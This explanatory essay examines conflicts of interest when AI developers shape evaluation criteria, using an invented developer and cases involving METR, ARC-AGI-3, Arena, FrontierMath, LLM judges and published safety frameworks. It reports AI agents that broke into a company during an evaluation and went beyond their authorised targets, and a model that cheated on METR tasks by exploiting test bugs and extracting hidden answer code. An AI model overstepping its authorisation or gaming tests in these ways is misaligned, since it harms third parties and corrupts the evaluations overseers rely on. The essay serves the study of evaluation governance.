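# Conflicts of interest when AI developers or their representatives set the criteria for evaluating AI

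## What counts as a conflict of interest in setting evaluation criteria?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system or of the company that builds it. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how well a model answers medical questions or whether it can break into a computer network. Others measure behaviour, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. Still others check whether a developer follows the safety practices it has announced. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments may rely on the same results when regulating.

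The evaluated party is the developer whose system or practices are being assessed, and very often it also writes the test. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop in October 2024 that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Self-grading is the more familiar complaint, and the usual answer is to have an outsider do the grading, but this doesn't change who writes the test.

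### Five decisions

Whoever organises an evaluation chooses what to measure, the method and the pass mark. The method covers the tasks, the number of attempts at each task, the tools the model may use and the way its answers are scored. The evaluation criteria are the rules set by these choices, together with whatever follows from a pass or a fail. An evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the test, applies the criteria and reports a finding. Someone must also decide how much of the result and the method to publish.

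Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, use a coarser division into developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation, and see a conflict of interest for AI companies at every stage. They also warn that these stages are not clearly separate. An evaluator may be unable to interpret a score without knowing in detail how the test was built, and some methods need as much access to the model during development as when the test is run.

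Halden, an invented developer, has promised not to release any model that is good at cyberattacks, so a high score on a cyberattack evaluation is bad for Halden. Halden decides that the evaluation will cover break-ins to simulated office networks, that the model will get one attempt at each of 40 networks, and that it will pass if it gets into fewer than half. Halden then hires a scrupulous outside evaluator and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. The model gets into 8 networks, or 20%, so it passes, and the evaluator's report is accurate.

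Changing a single decision can turn the pass into a fail, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the model has a one-in-five chance of breaking into each network on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. With ten attempts per network, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the evaluator should expect the model to get into roughly 36 of the 40 networks and fail. If the model gets only one attempt per network but the pass mark is set at 10%, on the ground that one break-in in five is too many, then getting into the same 8 networks is a fail. The model would also fail under the original method and pass mark if the test were writing phishing emails and it succeeded at 70% of those tasks.

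None of Halden's original choices is absurd. A single attempt is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and reasonable people could defend a pass mark of 50%. But the evaluator's honesty protects the public only against a false score, not against an accurate score on a test that was unlikely to produce an unfavorable result.

Publishing an evaluation helps if the criteria are published too, because readers can then object to specific choices, such as giving the model one attempt. They can't do that if all they see is "independently tested, passed". *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats disclosure of an audit's scope and method as critical, especially while benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) vary and have not been standardised.

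### Primary and secondary interests

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, defined it in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993) as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on professional judgement about a primary interest. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, quotes this definition with Thompson's examples, in which a patient's welfare and the validity of research are primary interests and financial gain is a secondary one. Spevick then raises the worry that industry sponsors will begin to set research agendas, since they could influence which questions are studied without anyone falsifying data.

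The primary interest in an AI evaluation is a correct answer to the question it is meant to settle, usually whether a system is safe enough for some use. Revenue, a launch date and a lead over a rival are secondary interests. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, Thompson (2009) calls most secondary interests legitimate and even desirable within limits, and objects only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional's decisions. He explains that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count than ambition or friendship, and he does not claim that money corrupts more.

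A conflict in this sense is a fact about someone's situation. According to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, it exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone. Halden had a conflict of interest even if its staff chose one attempt per network purely to save money. Choosing it in order to pass would be a different and worse offence, and Thompson wants to distinguish between the two.

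Professionals who are told they have a conflict of interest often ask to be judged by their actual decisions instead. Thompson replies that outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision, and that an inquiry thorough enough to try would be intrusive. Thompson adds that decision makers do not always know their own motives, and that people competent to judge a decision on its merits may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The National Academies also cite social science evidence that even small gifts may influence a decision without the recipient noticing.

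The National Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from conflicts of obligation, in which two duties conflict and neither takes priority. A developer deciding whether to keep the questions of a bioweapons test secret has a conflict of obligation, because it must choose between openness and public safety. If the secret pages would also embarrass the developer a week before a launch, it has a conflict of interest as well, and it can justify the secrecy on safety grounds without disclosing that interest.

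Conflicts also come in degrees. Thompson grades the likelihood of undue influence by the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship behind it, and how much discretion the professional has. He grades the seriousness by the value of the primary interest, the reach of the consequences and the extent of accountability. He observes that a researcher who follows conventional methods has little room for improper influence. AI evaluation has few settled conventions, so the people who write its criteria have more room. On accountability, Thompson notes that peer review is a better check on the results of a particular study than on the direction of research as a whole. Similarly, an outsider who reruns Halden's 40 networks is well placed to catch a wrong score but can do little about a test that measures the wrong thing.

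### Judging one's own case

An old legal rule, *nemo iudex in sua causa* (no one should be judge in their own case), addresses this kind of conflict. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, finds it in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code and in Bonham's Case of 1610. In that case, the English judge Edward Coke held that the censors of a college of physicians could not be both judges and parties. The college claimed the power to fine or imprison people for practising without a licence, and apparently kept part of the fines.

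A judge applies an existing rule to particular facts, whereas whoever sets evaluation criteria writes the rule and so decides which facts will count. James Madison extended the maxim that no one should judge their own case to rule-writing in *Federalist 10* (1787), an essay defending the proposed US constitution. He described legislators as "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine", and gave the example of a law on private debts, in which creditors and debtors both have a stake.

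Vermeule regards Madison's use of the maxim that no one should judge their own case as metaphorical, since a legislator votes on general rules and may have only an indirect interest in them. The distinction has some force, because a general rule also binds its author's rivals, and an author who cannot foresee the cases has less chance to rig the outcome. A developer that writes criteria for its own model faces neither constraint, since the criteria may apply to nobody else and the developer can try the model out before deciding what the official test will contain. Bias is also harder to detect in the writing of a rule than in its application. Anyone can catch a judge misapplying a rule by comparing the verdict with the text, but if the rule itself is too lenient, the verdict will match the text and the comparison won't reveal the problem.

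More broadly, Vermeule argues that the maxim is a half-truth because impartiality competes with other goods, such as expertise, low cost and the energy of institutions. Sometimes no impartial body exists, and the maxim rules out every option. He proposes asking whether a conflict can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. For AI, the answers depend on who else could write the criteria. The candidates include government institutes, academics, evaluation firms and state-licensed private verifiers, several of which have ties to developers.

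### Delegates and dependent outsiders

A developer can shape criteria without writing them. It may act through a delegate, meaning a person or body that takes part in setting criteria on its behalf, such as a nominated board member, a committee representative or a trade association. A delegate may earn nothing from the model and still owe its seat to a company that does. (Whether a legal duty of loyalty to the standard-setting body would override that tie is a separate question.)

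An outside evaluator who depends on a developer can have a conflict of interest even if they don't represent the developer and sincerely want to find faults. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluation firm that needs repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. Evaluators can also depend on developers for things other than fees. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes Uhura, a benchmark in African languages from the research community Masakhane. The team designed the benchmark and published independently, but several co-authors worked for OpenAI, which also gave the team free credits. The team tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' own online services, and the companies could have ended that access at any time.

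Adan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of design authority. Framework authority is the power to set the rules of an evaluation, including what counts as harm, which metrics and automated scorers to use, and how to analyse the results. Content authority is the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within a framework someone else has set. They separately ask who holds infrastructure authority, control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the test needs.

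The researchers used this scheme to code twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. In four, outside institutions controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design. In five, African teams led the design but controlled no infrastructure. In the other three, African teams led the design and had at least partial control of the infrastructure. Only two projects reached high independence, and both teams had authority over design and infrastructure. No project with design authority alone exceeded partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

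In three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. This finding comes from 29 records of the roles played by ten institutes. Kenya annotated answers in Kiswahili in one exercise and wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the next. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, supplied the annotation guides and led the analysis. The automated scorers in that exercise disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a record of running models, so national income alone does not explain the pattern. Public documents cannot show whether either country chose its role.

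Most of this evidence concerns dependence on lead institutes and suppliers of computing, and little of it is about developers' self-interest. But the distinction between framework and content also applies to developers. If Halden invites a consumer group to add ten networks to its test, the group contributes content, but Halden still decides how many attempts the model gets and how many break-ins are too many.

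### The case for developer involvement

Developers know their systems best, and much of the relevant knowledge exists nowhere else. Eliciting a dangerous capability from a model can take elaborate prompting, extra tools and many rounds of trial and error on that model, often before release, when companies are least willing to give outsiders access. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that much of the expertise and data is in the private sector. They also argue that when harm may be imminent and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so, which will sometimes be the company.

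NTIA judged in March 2024 that internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones, but that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. The comments it cites for the first judgement are from the US Chamber of Commerce, the software company Workday and three technology trade associations. These commenters had a stake in the question, though they may well have been right.

Criteria set by outsiders can also be outdated or irrelevant. Vermeule cites James Landis, who in 1938 defended American regulatory agencies against the charge that they were judges in their own cause. Landis complained that the courts, the supposedly neutral alternative, lacked expertise and, worse, were slow to adjust to current demands. Similarly, if a committee takes two years to agree on a test of chatbots, by the time it publishes the test people may be worried instead about agents that run software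 by themselves. A pass would then reassure people about the wrong systems.

Thompson allows for this argument in his own account. He writes that letting the scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent help design the clinical trial may be the only way to get scientifically valid results. He would limit that scientist's role to areas where the expertise is unique. For example, a patent holder might advise on dosage without serving as principal investigator. He also insists on sustained independent oversight, because "management" of a conflict without it amounts to permitting the conflict.

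The expertise argument supports an AI developer's claim to set some criteria much better than others. It gives the developer almost no special standing to set the pass mark, because how much risk the public should bear is not a technical fact about the model. When choosing what to measure, a developer may spot dangers that outsiders miss, but may also prefer not to look for them. The choice of method is difficult because the developer's knowledge of how to get the most out of a model is most useful there, but the same choice can also keep the score down. In Halden's case, allowing one attempt instead of ten kept the score at 20% when it could have been 89%.

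## How can the choice of criteria change an AI test result?

Halden passed its cyberattack test because its model got only one attempt at each network. Similar choices can affect the results of real AI tests just as much, even when the people making those choices have nothing to gain from the outcome.

### Which risk, and how much of it

Evaluators can't test for "cyber risk" directly, so they have to turn it into a list of tasks, and a danger that isn't on the list can't affect the score. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI responded by building a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported that the model did this in 0% of cases, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had gone past the authorised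 target in 48%.

Writing a test after an accident is sensible, and OpenAI knew more about this accident than almost anyone. But OpenAI both trained Astra and chose which kind of overreach to test for, so the 0% result is weak evidence about other kinds. OpenAI said that Sol ran without production safeguards but didn't give Astra's test conditions in the same sentence. If Astra had safeguards and Sol didn't, some of the improvement came from the safeguards.

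A pass mark is easy to abuse if the developer can set it after seeing the scores. Setting it beforehand helps, but every score has a margin of error, and someone must decide how to treat that margin. If a model breaks into 8 of 40 networks, the standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 10% to 35%. Suppose the rate must be below 30% to pass. Halden passes if only the best estimate of 20% counts, but fails if the whole interval must be below the mark. The stricter rule gives Halden a reason to pay for a bigger test, because testing more networks would narrow the interval. Under the looser rule, Halden isn't penalized for running a small, noisy test. Developers face the same choice when they write thresholds into their own safety frameworks.

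### Counting attempts and counting cheats

The calculation behind Halden's 89% works for any number of independent attempts. A model that succeeds on a fraction *p* of single attempts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. Halden's model, with *p* at 0.2, would score 49% with three attempts and 59% with four. With a pass mark of 50%, a committee deciding whether three or four attempts is more realistic would in effect be deciding whether Halden may release the model.

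A different rule could require success on all ten attempts. The same model would then score 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. That rule suits a bank buying an AI system to process payments, which needs it to work every time, while an attacker who can retry without consequences needs it to work only once. The number of attempts should therefore depend on who might use the model and how a failed attempt would affect them. A developer that picks the number for convenience makes an unstated assumption about attackers.

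The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts may not be. If Halden's model always gets into the same 8 networks and never into the other 32, ten attempts still produce a score of 20%. If the networks vary in difficulty, the true figure is between 20% and 89%, though it could be higher if the model learns from its failures. A test with one attempt per network can't distinguish these cases, and Halden has little reason to run the extra attempts that would.

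Scoring gets harder when a model cheats. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

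METR usually counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheats as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding those attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, but it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each of these rules is defensible. Treating cheating as failure shows what the model achieves within the rules, though it may understate what the model could have done had it tried honestly. Treating it as success gives credit for the ability to find a hole in a test, which is a real skill but not the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts avoids counting cheating as either success or failure, but it assumes that the tasks on which Sol cheated were no harder or easier for it than the rest.

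METR published all three numbers and considered none of them robust. It still concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because its own measurements were not robust, METR based its judgement partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. A less careful publisher could have used the same runs to report only 11.3 hours to reassure regulators, or only 270 hours to impress customers.

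### What the model may remember

The harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls what the model sees, which tools it has and how much it remembers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much the harness can affect a result. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules by playing.

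In July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI complained about ARC Prize's test harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to how the harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

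OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it also had a decent technical argument, because Sol runs with those settings on in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize had chosen a generic harness so that it could compare companies' models on equal terms, which is harder with a harness tailored to each company.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings that any customer can switch on. He conceded that this could put companies on unequal terms, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

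GPT-6 Astra then took the test both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

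Independent bodies published both the METR figures and the ARC Prize figures, and neither set shows bad faith by those bodies or by OpenAI. ARC Prize explains that one of its two harnesses measures how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. That seems right to the extent that readers know which of the two a score measures, but often they didn't. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the jump was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

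ARC Prize takes donations from AI labs, so it has a possible conflict of its own. The ARC Prize testing policy gives donors no say over methods or publication, keeps staff with a personal interest in a lab out of decisions about that lab, and has three academics review the methodology. The policy also caps the cost of a run on the non-public tasks at $10,000, yet every Astra run in the published results cost more than $17,000. The cap may have been set for cheaper benchmarks. The discrepancy is small, and readers could notice it only because ARC Prize published both its rules and its costs.

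### Keeping the best of many runs

A developer can also influence the published result by running a test repeatedly and choosing which run to report, even if every run is fair.

Suppose scores vary by chance around a true value, following the normal distribution (the bell curve). The average of ten scores is an unbiased estimate of the true value, but the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above it, and the lowest the same distance below. Suppose Halden ran its whole 40-network test ten times on a model whose true success rate is 20%. The expected number of break-ins per run would be 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so the lowest run should show about 4. By publishing only that run, Halden could report a success rate of 10%. It could get a similar effect by testing ten versions of the model, or by choosing the verifier whose results suit it best.

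*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused a popular ranking of allowing this. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where users type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model using a statistical method called Bradley–Terry. The researchers combined records of about two million of these contests from between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also sampled live contests from January to March 2025 to look for unreleased models under false names.

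*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private model variants from Meta just before the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. The paper's conference abstract describes one provider that tested 27 variants and then made only one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their criticism of the criteria, like OpenAI's criticism of ARC-AGI-3, therefore came from a party being evaluated. Working for a developer also let them test the leaderboard by submitting models. In March 2025 they submitted two copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.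 Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The paper's simulation is weaker evidence. The summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the body gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena replied that the researchers had picked the spread of scores themselves, so the resulting gain did not come from real Arena data. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It added that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also noted that the margins of error on the two identical copies overlapped.

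The two sides disagree less about luck than they appear to. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If those are ordinary 95% intervals, the standard deviation is roughly 11 points and two copies of one model should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable, as Arena argues. But with that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would still beat the average by about 17 points, enough to pass several rivals. Arena's lower estimate makes sense for scores based on more votes, which are less noisy. In either case, luck alone can't plausibly produce 100 points.

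Larger gains must come from real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique of the simulation, argues that those gains are legitimate because one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model. On this view, if variant 14 really is better, the developer does nothing wrong by releasing it. This is a good reply if "better on Arena" means better in general, but a developer can also make a model that is better mainly at pleasing Arena's voters.

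Llama 4 is an example. In a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025), Arena's organisers complained that Meta should have made clearer that the version it tested was customised for human preference. They added the publicly downloadable version separately. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

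Willison thought that the organisers had ignored the most interesting complaint, about unpublished scores. A developer that tests dozens of models and publishes only one score withholds evidence about how good its models usually are. Singh and colleagues wanted to ban developers from withdrawing scores and suggested a limit of three private variants at a time.

The operators changed other things instead. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* treated the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes came in. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required developers that wanted a score on launch day to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical, and it ruled out stopping the test of a public model once it had begun. The new votes remove most of the benefit of a lucky score, and the written confirmation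 makes a repeat of the Llama 4 confusion less likely. But Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw them, leaving those scores unpublished.

### Who owns the questions

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, raised a different worry because OpenAI, whose models were evaluated on it, had funded the test. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December.

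Epoch then named its funder, but it explained who owned the problems and who could see them only after contributors and outsiders raised concerns. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written consent to share the problems with anyone else. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying. The Decoder reported that most had expected only Epoch to use their work.

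Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch accepted that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness from the start. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch also described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. A verbal agreement is hard for an outsider to check. Even a company that kept to it would have an advantage over its rivals, because it could study which kinds of problem its model got wrong and adjust its methods before a launch.

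The scores later diverged. OpenAI claimed 25% for o3 in December, but Epoch published a lower result in April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), which was about 10% according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. The gap may have a cause other than OpenAI's access to the problems. OpenAI said that the o3 it released had been "tuned for speed" (Gülen, 2025), so Epoch may have tested a different version of the model.

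The smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported over 32% and Epoch found 11%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different set of problems, but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The best evidence would come from the set of 50, because a model that had memorised solutions should do noticeably worse on problems whose solutions its developer had never seen.

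Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to proactively disclose both to the public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's current page, discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access to some of the problems. These changes address the secrecy, but OpenAI still has that access. The page also records that Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, which suggests that honest mistakes can also affect a large part of a test.

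### When a developer's model does the grading

A developer's own model can represent it in testing. Many AI tests ask for essays, plans or long pieces of code. Testers can't mark these with a simple answer key, so they often use a language model to grade them. They also use models to write questions. A model has no financial interest in the result, but its developer shaped its standards in training, and it may share the habits of the model it is grading.

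In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries to others that human readers rated equally good, and they could identify their own more often than by chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the bias grew as their recognition improved.

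Switching to a different model from the same company may not solve this. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a judge model favoured models trained on text written by the judge itself, by a model it descended from or by another model in the same family.

Some of this favouritism may be deserved, because a strong model often writes the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tried to separate deserved from undeserved favouritism by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers mostly when those answers were better. But when a strong model got a question wrong, it was especially likely to prefer its own wrong answer. This is a problem for safety testing, where a grader most needs to catch the errors that a developer's models share.

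In September 2026 Anthropic used its own models to rate how far AI had automated its research and development. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a high rating would make the company's products look impressive and a low one would make its risks look more manageable. The experiments above compared pieces of text, which is a different task from judging how much of a research project an AI system led, so they don't show that Anthropic's ratings were wrong. An outside group could check the ratings by having people and rival companies' models rate a sample of the same work without seeing the original ratings.

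### Choices that would look the same either way

None of these cases shows why people made the choices they did. OpenAI's argument for a better harness served its interests and also had merit. Halden's decision to allow a single attempt both saved money and kept the score down. To estimate how much conflicts of interest distort AI test results, beyond the ordinary disagreements and errors of a young field, researchers would need evidence that separates self-interest from other reasons.

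Comparing tests on which developers want opposite results could help show whether self-interest influenced their choice of criteria. Developers usually want high scores on benchmarks of general ability and low scores on tests of dangerous ability. If a developer gives its model ten attempts and its best harness on a mathematics benchmark, but one attempt and a generic harness on a cyberattack test, cost is a less convincing excuse, because it applied to both tests. A single example would prove little, since the tests might differ for good reasons. A consistent pattern across many tests and several developers would be much harder to justify, particularly if dated records showed which criteria each developer had considered and whether it had seen the scores before choosing.

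Published reports rarely contain enough for this. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on frontier AI systems, giving each topic 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. They graded how fully the reports described the evaluations, not how well the evaluators had done them. The reports averaged 1.25 on what was evaluated and 1.15 on how, but 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

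## What happens when a developer is audited against its own safety framework?

Most evaluation reports lack a dated record of their criteria, but safety frameworks come close to providing one. A safety framework is a developer's document stating which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs, and Anthropic logs its amendments. An auditor can compare what the company did with what it promised, and anyone can see when the promise changed.

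### From threshold to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which is no longer in force, clearly illustrates how a safety framework works. Anthropic set capability thresholds, one of which was the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then tested its models against these thresholds. The burden of proof was on Anthropic, which had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model fell well short of it.

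A model that crossed the weapons threshold needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Staff wrote a report on whether the safeguards met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, made the "ultimate determination". Before going ahead, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard and no temporary measure was adequate, it had to withdraw the model. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

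The same two officials proposed amendments to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic therefore chose which dangers to test for, wrote the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results, and it could change any of these later.

### The promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 already included an exception in a footnote, under which Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections.

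Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The difference is largest for models that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that their developers make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Its own plan is mostly a list of activities, such as ambitious security research, central logs of AI development and published reports, and an auditor could confirm all of them without learning whether the model was safe.

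In Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race with a competitor that takes inadequate precautions.

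Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones to set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, and a company could sincerely believe it while also profiting from it. The first promise is hard to audit because it depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead, and the best evidence of that belief is in Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. An auditor could check whether executives considered a pause but couldn't fail the company for deciding against one.

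Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff draft it, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Trust usually hear afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible because a company competing with others will be tempted to use that argument.

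About once a year, Anthropic will also commission a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could pass a Risk Report that was on time and properly signed but reached the wrong conclusion. External reviewers of the Risk Reports have a broader job. They will see nearly everything, criticise the reasoning and publish their disagreements, and they must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic is only required to use them when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information from the public version. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that none of its models yet required external review. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the choice of reviewers.

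### Astra and the word "sufficiently"

OpenAI's equivalent document is its Preparedness Framework, and its hardest test so far was the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. The model can either find previously unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

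Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had been trained on those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

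OpenAI could have tried to avoid this result by arguing that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems. Instead, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had used the same definition in its preliminary statement on Astra, where it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it does not seem to have moved this threshold after seeing the scores. This is good evidence that a self-written framework can make a company do something costly, although the Hugging Face attack in July had given OpenAI other reasons for caution.

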